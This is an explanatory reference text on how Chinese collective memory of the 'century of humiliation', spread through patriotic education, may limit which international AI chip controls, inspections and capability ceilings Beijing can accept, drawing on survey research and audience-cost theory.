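# How memories of foreign coercion limit the AI arrangements governments can accept

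## The memories and the AI arrangements at issue

In August 2025 the Chinese government urged Chinese companies not to buy the H20, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, weeks after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell it to them again. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the guidance was strongest against using the chip for government or national-security work. Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* relayed a Financial Times account that some senior Chinese leaders found it "insulting" that the US commerce secretary spoke on television of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

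Britain went to war with China in 1839 to protect its opium trade. Chinese schools teach that war as the start of about a hundred years in which foreign powers forced unequal terms on the country, and several other governments teach comparable histories. These histories matter for AI because many proposals for controlling it would restrict, expose or burden one country more than another. A government whose citizens have learned to see such terms as humiliating may find them hard to accept, even when they would make the country safer.

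### Collective memory and chosen trauma

Nobody alive remembers the Opium War, but it survives in collective memory, a shared account of the past that schools, museums, media and families pass on, even to people who did not live through it. The modern use of the term goes back to a 1925 book by the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs. *Social Memory Studies* (Olick and Robbins, 1998) explains that Halbwachs argued that people recall the past coherently only with the help of the groups to which they belong, but he did not believe in a group mind. *The Collective Memory Reader* (Olick, Vinitzky-Seroussi and Levy, 2011) includes a passage stating that "it is individuals as group members who remember", and those individuals differ in how strongly they feel what they share. "China remembers" is therefore shorthand for a very large number of such individuals remembering the same story.

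Halbwachs also distinguished collective memory, the part of the past that still shapes who people think they are, from history, the part that no longer matters much to their lives. A group's memory fades as its older members die, but people can keep it alive by commemorating events they never experienced. On this reasoning, the defeats of the 1840s should have become history long ago without such commemoration. Commemoration takes organised effort, and much of the dispute over China concerns who makes that effort and why.

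Some of the critics whom Olick and Robbins survey fear that the term treats individuals as automatons who obey a collective will, and others think it adds nothing to older words such as "myth" and "tradition". The historian Peter Burke answered that without some such term scholars would overlook how groups influence their members' ideas. The criticism is still useful, because researchers who show that a state spreads an account of the past have not yet shown that people believe it or act on it.

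The psychoanalyst Vamik Volkan coined a narrower term, "chosen trauma", for a defeat that a group makes central to its identity. In *Large-group psychodynamics and massive violence*, he defines it as the shared mental image of an event in which the group suffered catastrophic loss, humiliation and helplessness at the hands of enemies. People who can neither mourn the loss nor reverse the humiliation pass on to their children an image of their injured selves and the task of putting things right. Over decades, that image comes to link the group's members, and political leaders can revive it.

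Volkan's main example is the Battle of Kosovo in 1389. The Serbian myth of the battle took shape about 70 years after the fighting. As the six-hundredth anniversary approached, the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević encouraged a tour that took the remains of Prince Lazar, who died in the battle, to almost every Serb town and village, where crowds in black received them. Volkan's evidence comes from clinical work and from years of unofficial talks between hostile groups. The idea that millions of people "mourn" is an analogy, as Volkan partly concedes by noting that a large group does not have one brain. Even so, the theory draws attention to the unfinished task within a chosen trauma and to how long the trauma can lie dormant before a leader uses it, both of which a plain account of collective memory can miss.

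### The century of humiliation

The Chinese call the period from 1839 to 1949 the century of humiliation. In *The "Century of Humiliation" and China's National Narratives*, Kaufman (2011) told a US congressional commission that Chinese rulers before this period expected deference from distant states as well as from their neighbours. Britain won the First Opium War, and in the Treaty of Nanjing of 1842 it took Hong Kong Island, an indemnity and the right to trade at five ports. Later agreements added extraterritoriality, under which foreigners accused of crimes in China answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts. In 1860, during a second war, British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace outside Beijing. Japan, which the Chinese had long regarded as a younger brother, defeated China in 1895 and took Taiwan.

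Five years later the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing, and troops from eight powers captured the city. Under the 1901 settlement, China had to pay 450 million taels of silver over 39 years (the Boxer indemnity), accept foreign garrisons near the capital and stop importing arms for at least two years. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and began a full-scale invasion of China in 1937.

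Accounts differ on when the century ended. Kaufman gives the official date, 1949, when the Communist Party founded the People's Republic. In *The Past's Transformative Power* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2020), the political scientist Zheng Wang ends it with Japan's defeat in 1945. The choice matters politically because ending the century in 1949 makes the Party the rescuer. Wang also insists that the violence described in Chinese textbooks happened, even though the textbooks are incomplete. The United States has a smaller part in the story than Britain or Japan. In *Key Themes in Sino-American History* (2026), Lorenzo and Murphy point out that Britain and France did most to impose the treaties, but American merchants and missionaries also benefited from the ports and legal privileges.

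The lesson people drew from these events changed over time. Many Chinese thinkers at first blamed China, which they saw as stagnant and complacent, and wanted it to become more like the West. By the 1920s, on Kaufman's account, the blame had shifted to the foreign powers, and the new political parties had found that denouncing "unequal treaties" won them support. A third lesson, "the backward will be beaten", now dominates official commemoration. *‘The Backward Will Be Beaten’* (Yi Wang, 2020) describes this slogan as tracing the humiliation to economic, military and technological backwardness. Stalin made a similar argument in *On the Tasks of Workers in the Economy* (1931), where he opposed slowing industrialisation because "those who fall behind get beaten". Macmillan's *Stalin Justifies the Five-Year Plan* reprints the passage in which he went on to list the Mongol khans, Turkish beys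 and Japanese barons who had beaten Russia.

This lesson applies to AI more directly than the grievance about treaties does. If backwardness invites attack, an agreement that keeps China behind in a leading technology is dangerous, however politely the other side words it. But the slogan doesn't settle which chips to use, because fear of falling behind could equally justify refusing to depend on Nvidia and building Chinese chips, or buying every Nvidia chip on offer.

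Chinese elites also draw different lessons from the century of humiliation. Apart from the recovery of Taiwan, which Kaufman calls perhaps the only non-negotiable demand, they disagree about whether a stronger China should work within the existing international order, keep its distance from it or try to change it. The most wary see outside demands on China as a more sophisticated form of the old unequal demands. Some of them attacked even the American wish that China become a "responsible stakeholder" as colonialist. Yi Wang also found intellectuals and internet users who challenge the slogan about backwardness.

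Other countries have comparable memories of different events. Indians remember British rule, which ended in 1947, and that memory influences Indian objections to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favours the countries that already had nuclear weapons. Iranians remember Russian and British domination in the nineteenth century and the 1953 coup, in which American and British intelligence services helped overthrow Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh. Russian accounts describe invasions from the Mongols to the German attack of 1941, and official ones also claim that Western governments took advantage of a weakened Russia in the 1990s.

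### Three kinds of AI arrangement

Training and running advanced AI models take large amounts of computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips that few companies can design or make. Most plans for controlling AI across borders therefore work through these chips and the data centres that house them. These plans fall into three kinds, which differ in whom they restrict, whom they expose to outside scrutiny and who makes the decisions.

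An export control is a government rule that forbids or licenses the sale of certain goods or technology abroad. The seller's government decides alone, without a vote by the countries affected. The rule restricts foreign buyers, and the seller's own companies lose customers, but buyers have to reveal how they use the goods only if a licence requires them to report it. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS (2026)) moved to stop customers from getting round its chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,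 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned users.

China therefore cannot accept or reject an export control as it could a treaty. It can choose whether to buy what remains on sale, whether to retaliate, and what to offer in return for looser controls. The nearest parallel in the old settlements is the arms embargo of 1901, but the powers made China sign that one.

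In an inspection, outsiders check what chips a country or company holds and what it does with them. They may visit data centres, read records or rely partly on location verification, a chip feature that lets the seller or the seller's government check where the chip is. Inspections make other limits enforceable rather than restricting anyone directly. The burden falls on whoever owns the machines, because inspectors may learn where they are, how many there are and perhaps which of them serve the armed forces. An international agency, two rivals who inspect each other, or the seller's government may make the decisions. Reciprocal visits would expose both sides, whereas location verification on American chips in Chinese data centres would expose only China. The treaty era again offers a parallel, since foreigners ran China's maritime customs service from the 1850s and so had the country's trade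 figures.

A capability ceiling is an agreed upper limit on how powerful AI systems, or the computing power behind them, may become. It is the only one of the three arrangements that requires consent by definition, since each government that signs has a say in the number. Even a ceiling that applies to every country can affect them unequally. A ceiling just above the best existing models would stop the leading country and leave the others room to catch up, while a freeze on each country's stock of chips would lock in the present gap. Every country under a ceiling also has to submit to some form of inspection, because otherwise none could tell whether the others were complying. Whoever does the inspecting gains influence that the agreement may not mention.

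### From an old defeat to a present decision

A memory of foreign coercion limits what a government accepts only if four things happen in order. First, foreign powers coerce the country, or its people believe that they did. Second, someone teaches the event to people who did not witness it. Third, the teaching either leads the public to expect defiance or forms the beliefs of the leaders themselves. Fourth, that expectation or belief rules out a deal the government would otherwise have taken, which shrinks the win-set, the range of international deals a leader could get accepted at home.

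The early steps are the easiest to establish. In the 1990s the Chinese state put the century of humiliation at the centre of its patriotic education programme. *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports a survey experiment with 1,890 Chinese internet users in which reminders of past victimisation increased people's sense of national humiliation and their suspicion of foreign governments in disputes. The evidence is weakest for the last step, from public attitudes to decisions in Beijing.

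Another difficulty with tracing the influence of memory through leaders' beliefs is that a refusal that seems to come from memory may be a response to recent events. China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in a 2018 speech, published in 2021 as *Strive to Become the World’s Primary Center for Science*, that core technologies sometimes "cannot be purchased when needed" and that China must hold them in its own hands. A believer in "the backward will be beaten" would say this, but any leader might have said it that spring, when the first Trump administration was threatening China's access to foreign components.

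There are three competing answers about that last step. Zheng Wang argues that memory binds leaders. In Columbia University Press' *Interview with Zheng Wang, author of Never Forget National Humiliation*, he warns that a government that relies too heavily on history for its legitimacy may find it harder to satisfy its own people and to engage with other countries. Lorenzo and Murphy argue that leaders use the memory, with the Party presenting China as an irresistible market or as a victim depending on the occasion. The third answer is that material interest explains most refusals. This is consistent with a commentary by the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, summarised in EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026), which argues that Beijing wants Nvidia out of its market eventually but needs its chips for now.

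Events after the H20 episode support the argument from interest, at least on timing. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly ready to allow limited purchases of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that analysts thought the aim was to ease a shortage of computing power for training models while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. The history in the textbooks had not changed in eleven months, but the chip on offer had. Memory could still matter if being seen to accept humiliating terms damages a leader politically (a concession cost). A leader might refuse to accept that damage for a weak chip but accept it for a strong one.

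The other two answers are harder to separate, partly because Zheng Wang accepts much of what Lorenzo and Murphy describe. Wang argues that the Party began teaching the humiliation to restore its legitimacy after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, and that the story then became so entrenched in institutions and everyday speech that it was difficult to change. A story the Party promoted for its own purposes can therefore end up restricting it. During the trade talks of 2018, the state-controlled Global Times asked in a headline, "Is it now 1840?", and called the American terms an unequal treaty. An editor might print that because the public would not forgive a concession, or because Chinese negotiators wanted the Americans to think so.

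## How China teaches the memory, and what pupils take from it

Whether the Chinese public would forgive a concession depends partly on what people learned at school, and for forty years after 1949 schools taught little about humiliation. Zheng Wang, in *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory* (2008), calls the story taught under Mao Zedong a "victor narrative", in which the Communist Party led the Chinese people to independence. Historians of the time blamed foreign conquest mainly on the corruption and incompetence of China's own rulers, first the Qing emperors and then the Kuomintang, the Nationalist party that lost the civil war to the Communists. William Callahan, whom Wang cites, searched the records of the National Library of China and found no new book about "national humiliation" between 1947 and 1990.

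In the 1990s the Party turned to a story that already existed. Denunciations of the unequal treaties went back to the 1920s, and many people had heard about the Japanese invasion from their parents and grandparents.

### Why the Party revived the story

During the 1980s many Chinese lost faith in socialism, Marxism and the Party, and some intellectuals called for Western-style democracy. Five days after the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989, Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told the commanders enforcing martial law that the Party's biggest mistake of the decade had been in education. He said the Party had not told people enough "about what China was like in the old days". Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell later that year. In *A Historical Review of Chinese History Textbooks since 1949*, Xu treats those upheavals as the main reason for the new textbooks that followed.

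Jiang Zemin, the new Party leader, turned Deng's complaint into policy. In March 1991 he wrote to the education minister and a deputy, asking them to teach modern Chinese history at every level from kindergarten to university. The People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, printed the letter. Wang explains that a leader's letter or speech prompts Chinese ministries to draft formal documents, which carry at least as much weight as laws. Two such documents came out that August. One told officials to use historical relics for patriotic teaching. The other gave every school three years to add the new material to its curriculum, and presented history teaching as a defence against "peaceful evolution", the Party's name for foreign efforts to end communist rule without war.

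The full campaign began in August 1994, when the Party's Central Committee issued its Outline on Implementing Patriotic Education. Its stated aims were to raise national spirit, cohesion and pride, and to direct patriotic feeling towards building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". The Outline also required local governments to set up "patriotic education bases" and to stress patriotism on holidays from the Spring Festival to Children's Day. Callahan reads the campaign as an attempt to turn young people's protests away from the Party and towards foreigners. The official aims are wider than Callahan's reading, but Deng's speech and the campaign's timing support Wang's view that the Party wanted to recover its legitimacy.

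### Textbooks, examinations and museums

The People's Education Press, the official textbook publisher, published new history books for middle and high schools in 1992. The books replaced class struggle with the Chinese nation's struggle against foreign invaders, a change that Wang describes as one from "China as victor" to "China as victim". Their treatment of the Qing general Zuo Zongtang is typical. Earlier textbooks had condemned Zuo for suppressing the Taiping Rebellion, which the Party admired as a peasant rising. The new ones made him a national hero for defeating the Russians in Xinjiang. They also gave the Kuomintang considerable credit for fighting Japan, while earlier books had credited only the Communists.

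Pupils had a strong reason to learn the new version, because university places depend heavily on a national examination. Modern Chinese history became a compulsory high-school course in 1992. Under the 2002 guidelines it took 99 class-hours, compared with 60 for elective courses on ancient China or the modern world. The government added modern Chinese history to the politics paper because applicants for science degrees took that paper but not the history one.

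Several publishers produced competing textbooks under state supervision from the late 1980s, but in 2017 the government began to restore a single national series. Xu compared the editions and found that the new books date the war against Japan from the seizure of Manchuria in 1931 instead of the full invasion of 1937, so it lasts fourteen years instead of eight. They give more space to the Nanjing Massacre of 1937, in which Japanese troops killed many Chinese civilians, and less to the Kuomintang's part in the fighting. They also add criticism of US actions, including the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Donald Trump's trade war against China. Pupils therefore read about a current dispute with Washington in the same series as the Opium War.

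Undergraduates take a further compulsory course, The Outline of Modern Chinese History. A contributor to the teaching journal Education About Asia reports that many Chinese students sincerely believe Americans played a leading role in the Western colonisation of China, a larger role than they have in Lorenzo and Murphy's history. The writer thinks such courses must be encouraging anti-Western feeling but concedes that it is hard to tell how widely students hold these beliefs.

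The campaign also included sites for people to visit. In March 1995 the Ministry of Civil Affairs named 100 national "demonstration bases" for patriotic education. By Wang's count, 40 of them commemorate conflicts with foreigners. Twenty of these cover the war of 1937–45 against Japan, seven cover the Opium Wars, four cover the Korean War, and the rest cover smaller episodes or foreign aggression in general. Another 24 bases commemorate the civil war between the Communists and the Kuomintang, and most of the remainder are devoted to ancient monuments, Party leaders and model workers. Provinces and counties then created their own bases, and Wang estimates the total at more than 10,000. Schools, army units and government offices organise visits to them.

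Officials later tried to make the material more enjoyable. In 2004 seven ministries and Party departments recommended 100 films, 100 songs and 100 books on patriotic themes, including one called *Never Forget Our National Humiliation*. A programme of "red tourism" encouraged people to spend their holidays at revolutionary sites.

Most of the Party's earlier campaigns had been short, but for this one it set up permanent offices at different levels of government, with regular staff and money. Wang's view that the story became too entrenched to change easily draws on the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane, who argue that once a belief is built into rules and organisations, it can constrain policy even if nobody still believes it. An official who described an unequal AI agreement as harmless would contradict the textbooks, the museums and the Party's own account of why it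 rules.

### The 2019 Outline, the 2024 law and the war anniversary

Xi Jinping's government has added to this system without changing its direction. In November 2019 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new Outline. They kept students as the main audience and told officials to use social media and video games as well as classrooms.

China's legislature wrote patriotic education into law for the first time in October 2023, and the Patriotic Education Law took effect on 1 January 2024. According to the Australian Department of Education's *Patriotic Education Law of China* (2024), Articles 15 and 16 cover every kind of school from pre-school to university. Schools must link their courses to patriotic education, plan specific lessons on it and organise activities outside class, under the guidance of a local supervising body. Anyone who breaks the law, for instance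 by mishandling patriotic content, may face penalties under public-order rules or criminal charges.

Most of the law concerns life outside school. China Daily, a state-run newspaper, reported that every citizen should receive patriotic education, with separate measures for officials, employees, villagers and the residents of Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The subjects include the ideas of Party leaders, national symbols, defence, landscape and culture. The century of humiliation has no heading of its own in the Australian department's summary and would fall under the history of China and the Party. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), an American research group, describes much of the text as vague exhortation. The vague wording and possible criminal penalties are likely to make teachers cautious, since they cannot be sure what counts as mishandling.

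The largest recent commemoration was the military parade Xi presided over in Beijing in September 2025, for the eightieth anniversary of victory over Japan. Modern Diplomacy's *Ghosts of the Past* (2025) interprets the parade as part of Xi's programme of national "rejuvenation", which draws on the same history. Chinese cinemas also showed war films that season, including *Dead to Rights*, about the Nanjing Massacre, and *Evil Unbound*, about the Japanese army unit that experimented on prisoners. The anniversary presented both victory and suffering, so the "victim" story has not entirely replaced the "victor" one.

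### Knowledge, pride and readiness to punish a compromise

This teaching might change what pupils know about the events, how proud they are of China, or whether they would punish a leader who compromised with a foreign government. Only the last of these directly shrinks a leader's win-set, the range of agreements that would be accepted at home. A pupil can know the terms of the Treaty of Nanjing, feel proud of China and still welcome a useful deal with Washington.

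Wang's article relies on the order of events, and explicitly does not try to measure how far the campaign increased nationalism. The protests of 1989 were about corruption and dictatorship at home, while those that followed the campaign were against foreigners. About 100,000 people converged on the American embassy in Beijing after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Anti-Japanese protests spread to more than ten cities in 2005, and anti-French ones to more than 20 in 2008. Wang notes that most participants were students or people in their twenties, and calls them the "generation of patriotic education". The label fits the 2005 and 2008 protests better than those of 1999, because someone aged 25 in 1999 had turned 18 in 1992 and so had probably left school by the time the new textbooks arrived.

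In 2007, researchers asked 1,346 students at three Beijing universities to write down the events or periods that first came to mind when they thought of Chinese history. The Tang dynasty, a period of prosperity more than a thousand years ago, came first with 672 mentions, and the war against Japan came second with 514. When the researchers put the same question to students at seven universities in 2011 and 2012, the war came first with 260 mentions, just ahead of the Qing dynasty, which students mentioned mostly in connection with violence and foreign aggression. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political persecution from 1966 to 1976, came fourth. Schools cover it only briefly, so students had learned some of their history elsewhere.

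The researchers also interviewed 11 students at elite universities in 2007 about China's national traumas. Few named the century of humiliation. One called the country's autocratic tradition its biggest trauma, and another blamed a school system that rewards memorising. Such a small, elite group cannot represent the country, but their answers give reason to doubt that everyone who knows the official trauma has "chosen" it in Volkan's sense.

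How younger pupils repeat the official story also varies with where they live and which school they attend. The China Story's *What Does it Mean to Be ‘Chinese’?* describes a survey of high-school students in Shanghai and rural Henan, a poorer inland province. Most of their statements matched the language of patriotic education, but the Henan pupils used its stock phrases more readily, while some in Shanghai wrote that being Chinese meant living under a dictatorship. Students at Shanghai's vocational schools gave the bleakest answers, and one wrote that being Chinese meant becoming cheap labour. The researcher points out that pupils may have written what they thought they ought to.

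### Whether the textbooks change attitudes

*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studies the effect of textbooks by comparing similar pupils who read different ones in the high-school Politics course. Four provinces introduced new Politics textbooks in 2004, and all the others except Shanghai followed by 2010. Each province gave the new books only to pupils just starting high school, so pupils a year apart in the same province studied different material.

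In April and May 2013 the researchers invited all undergraduates at Peking University to take an online survey, and nearly 2,000 (18.6 per cent) completed it. Their statistical model treats each answer as the sum of the effects of the student's home province, the year the student started high school and the new textbook, plus random variation. This separates the textbook's estimated effect from lasting differences between provinces and from changes that affected a whole year-group everywhere.

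The new books moved several attitudes in the direction the government wanted, by about 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Students who had used them trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and other bodies outside government did not change, which suggests that the books did not simply make them more trusting in general. Cantoni and colleagues estimated that, for the median question, the books persuaded 8 per cent of the students who would otherwise have rejected the government's preferred view. Comparable estimates for Fox News viewers in the United States range from 3 to 8 per cent.

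The low response rate is a weakness, so the researchers later approached 446 students who had not answered and persuaded 347 of them to fill in a paper version. The effects were in the same direction in eight of the 12 groups of questions. They were similar in size for trust in government, but quite different for political behaviour and for students' faith in ordinary people's judgement.

This study is the best evidence that Chinese schoolbooks can change opinions for years, even among able students with internet access at a university known for liberal views. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of lessons on the century of humiliation. Students placed themselves on a scale from "world citizen" to "Chinese", and the new books moved them slightly towards "Chinese", but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The study also can't show the effect of the 1990s campaign as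 a whole, because students who used the old Politics books had grown up with patriotic education too, so it compared two versions of that education. None of its main questions were about foreign policy.

Zhou and Wang, in *Anti-Japanese Sentiment among Chinese University Students*, surveyed 1,458 students at three elite Beijing universities in June 2014 and found a significant link between nationalist propaganda, especially patriotic education, and dislike of Japan. Because they surveyed students only once, they could not establish which came first; students who already disliked Japan may have paid more attention to the propaganda. *Contentious Histories and the Perception of Threat* reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers randomly assigned Chinese and American university students invented textbook accounts of the Korean War that varied in source and in how favourable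 they were, and both factors changed how threatened the students felt. This agrees with the Stanford experiment on reminders of victimisation, but both experiments recorded reactions to a single text, so they don't show how long the feeling lasts or how it compares with the effect of years of lessons.

National pride in China is linked to what people believe about its history. *Historical knowledge and national identity* reports a nationally representative survey in which Chinese people who overestimated ancient China's achievements had a stronger sense of national identity, and those who underestimated them had a weaker one. Correcting people's mistakes did not change their national identity by a statistically significant amount. But the corrections were brief and the sample was too small to detect modest effects, so the experiment leaves open whether historical knowledge causes pride or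 pride affects what people think they know.

### Whether nationalism was rising

Survey results from Beijing do not suggest that the campaign steadily made people more nationalistic. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, has worked with researchers at Peking University on a survey of the city's residents that began in 1998. From 2002 the researchers asked people how strongly they agreed that they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, that China was better than most countries, and that everyone should support their government "even when it is wrong". ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reports that by 2015 the share who strongly agreed had fallen sharply on citizenship and on supporting the government, and risen slightly on China being better than most countries.

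Young people were also less nationalistic than their elders. In every round, residents born after 1978 were less likely to agree strongly with any of the three statements. The oldest of them were 13 when the new textbooks appeared in 1992, so they are roughly the people who went through secondary school under the campaign. The comparison cannot isolate the campaign's effect, because young and old Beijingers differ in more than their textbooks. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that patriotic education produced an unusually nationalistic generation.

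The answers also changed far too fast for schooling to explain. In 2007 about half of the young respondents strongly preferred Chinese citizenship to any other, and in 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics, more than 70 per cent did. By 2015 barely a quarter strongly agreed with the nationalist statements. Schools taught the century of humiliation throughout this period. Strongly negative views of the United States and Japan, by contrast, hardly changed between 2000 and 2015, despite a fatal collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001 and Japan's purchase of disputed islands in 2012.

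Johnston concludes that rising popular nationalism does not explain China's harsher foreign policy under Xi, and suggests that nationalism among the political elite deserves more study. Beijing is richer and better educated than most of China, although a nationwide survey in 2008 gave almost identical results. A more serious limit for the question of AI is that the published series ends in 2015, before the trade war, the chip controls and the textbooks that criticise both Trump and the United States. Average nationalism can also fall while a small minority grows angrier. The crowd outside the American embassy in 1999 was a tiny fraction of the city's population, but a leader may worry more about such a crowd than about the typical resident.

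None of these studies tested whether people would turn against a leader who accepted foreign terms. Researchers usually test that with invented crises in which a leader backs down. The nearest question in Johnston's survey is whether people should support their government even when it is wrong. Although this question is used to measure nationalism, people who agree with it should be the easiest to reconcile to a concession, because they would support the government that made it. The trust in officials that Cantoni and colleagues measured could help a leader in the same way. By 2015, older Beijingers were more than twice as likely as young ones to agree strongly that they should support their government even when it was wrong. The young were less nationalistic by this measure, but they may also have been less willing to forgive a deal they disliked.

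## What it costs a leader to be seen giving way

A leader who signs an unpopular deal with a foreign power can lose support at home for two reasons. The leader may have publicly vowed to refuse it, so signing looks weak or dishonest. Or the terms may look like an insult to the country, even if no official had mentioned them before. Political scientists have mostly studied broken vows, but the century of humiliation bears more directly on insulting terms.

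### Broken threats and humiliating terms

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, set out the theory of audience costs by modelling a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down after making a public threat suffers politically at home, and the damage grows as the confrontation goes on. This gives public threats some credibility, because the other side knows that bluffing would be politically damaging. It can also trap the leader who makes the threat, who may come to prefer war to backing down, even over something that was never worth a war. In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down.

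Fearon distinguished audience costs from the loss a leader suffers by conceding the issue itself, which doesn't depend on when the leader concedes or how far the crisis has gone. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) complain that some later writers use "audience cost" for any public anger at a leader who fails to protect the nation's honour. The concession cost of humiliating terms is part of what Fearon counted as the loss from conceding, so a leader can suffer it without having made an earlier threat.

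Suppose Beijing agreed to let American inspectors into Chinese data centres while no Chinese inspectors went to American ones. If Chinese officials had publicly vowed never to allow this, the leader would face an audience cost for breaking the vow and a concession cost for accepting one-sided terms. If they had never mentioned inspections, the leader would face only the concession cost. Diplomats can reduce audience costs by persuading both governments not to make public vows, but this does not reduce the concession cost of terms that remind people of the treaty Britain forced on China in 1842.

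### Who can punish an unelected leader

Fearon expected domestic audiences to be stronger in democracies. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, answered that most authoritarian leaders also depend on people who can remove them. She argues that leaders can face audience costs if some group at home can coordinate to punish them, if that group thinks worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who never made a threat, and if foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable.

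Single-party regimes usually meet these conditions, because senior officials rise through the party and can expect to keep their posts under a new leader. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him as Soviet leader after winning over the KGB, the secret police, which he did not personally control. Nearly all of them stayed in office. Personalist rulers such as Saddam Hussein personally control the police and appointments, so their subordinates have little chance to coordinate and much to lose. Weeks separated these regime types in data on military disputes and found that democracies were no better at making credible threats than most autocracies.

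China's place in this scheme is less certain now than when Weeks wrote. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping has since dismissed a number of senior generals. If China has moved towards personalist rule, Xi has less to fear from his colleagues than his predecessors had. Weeks's argument concerns elites, who don't need a free press to learn that their leader backed down, rather than the crowds and online commentators whom patriotic education might stir up. Those people cannot vote Xi out, so they could hurt him only by threatening public order or giving his rivals an opening.

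Putnam (1988) considers all these audiences together by comparing a leader in international talks to someone playing at two tables, with foreign negotiators at one and domestic groups at the other. The leader's win-set is all the deals that would pass a yes-or-no vote at home. The vote need not be formal, since ministries, interest groups or the public can block a deal by refusing to cooperate, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. People at home may therefore stop a government from honoring an agreement it fully meant to keep. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and a foreign partner may find it hard to distinguish from cheating.

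Publicity can shrink a government's win-set, the range of deals it can get accepted at home, even if the terms on offer don't change. Putnam's example is the secret talks between the United States and Iran in the 1980s on exchanging arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted a deal, but the talks collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

### An illustrative decision rule

The rule below is this reference's own illustration of how a concession cost removes a deal from the win-set, and its numbers are invented. A leader accepts a deal if

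V − p·h·d ≥ V0

V is the deal's value to the leader, and V0 is the value of no deal. The concession cost is p·h·d, where p is the chance that the public sees the terms, h is the weight of the memory of foreign coercion, and d is how unequal the terms look, from 0 (even) to 1 (wholly one-sided).

If a deal is worth 10 and no deal is worth 4, the leader will accept a concession cost of up to 6. Suppose the public will probably see the terms (p = 0.8), the memory is strong (h = 15) and the terms look fairly unequal (d = 0.6). The concession cost is then 7.2, and the leader refuses because the deal's net value, 2.8, is less than the value of no deal. The table compares this case with three others.

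| Case | p | h | d | Concession cost | Net value | V0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal terms, likely to become public | 0.8 | 15 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 4 | Refuse |
| More even terms | 0.8 | 15 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4 | Accept |
| Less publicity | 0.4 | 15 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4 | Accept |
| Original terms, but no deal is worse | 0.8 | 15 | 0.6 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 2 | Accept |

The memory has the same weight, h, in all four cases, but the leader refuses in only one. In the first case, h would have to exceed 12.5 to change the decision. A weaker memory would still reduce the leader's support, but an observer who looked only at the decision would see no effect. This is one reason a government's acceptance of an unequal deal doesn't prove that the memory was unimportant.

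The rule simplifies the politics. Because it multiplies the three terms, it counts no political loss from a perfectly even deal, however bitter the memory, although some citizens would object to any agreement with a country they hate. The second row also ignores the possibility that more even terms change what the deal is worth. A leader who had vowed to refuse would also have to subtract an audience cost for breaking the vow, and in the second row an audience cost above 2.4 would be enough to make the leader refuse again. Finally, a leader who personally finds the terms humiliating will mind them even if the public never hears of them, so p is irrelevant for that leader.

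Beijing tries to control how much its citizens see of a foreign crisis. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* contrasts two crises on the Chinese–Indian border. In 2017 the Chinese government issued more than 20 official statements during a 72-day standoff, and state media warned that the public's patience was running short. In 2020, after soldiers died in clashes, the government tried to minimize what the public knew. If it can keep border deaths quiet, it can probably do the same with some chip thresholds. Foreign inspectors would be harder to hide, and an American president who wanted credit for a deal might publish its terms anyway.

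### What Chinese respondents punished

To test whether people disapprove when a leader gives way, researchers can vary the story each person reads and keep everything else the same. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) repeated in China an experiment that the political scientist Michael Tomz had run in the United States. In 2014 they told 3,261 Chinese adults, recruited online, that one country had invaded its neighbour. A fifth of them read that China stayed out. The rest read that China threatened to intervene, and in some versions also moved or used its forces, before backing down.

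In China, disapproval was 12 percentage points higher when the country made a verbal threat and retreated than when it stayed out. Tomz found a 16-point difference in the United States. But retreating after the country's own troops had suffered casualties raised disapproval by 13 points in China and 32 in the United States. Li and Chen conclude that Chinese leaders may have more room for manoeuvre than democratic ones.

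In May 2015, Li and Chen gave another 2,114 people a story about a United Nations peacekeeping mission, because Chinese respondents might find a war on behalf of a distant country implausible. Promising troops and not sending them, or withdrawing them midway, raised disapproval by an average of 8.7 points compared with never joining. Of the 256 people who gave a usable explanation for disapproving, about 62 per cent mentioned China's reputation or credibility.

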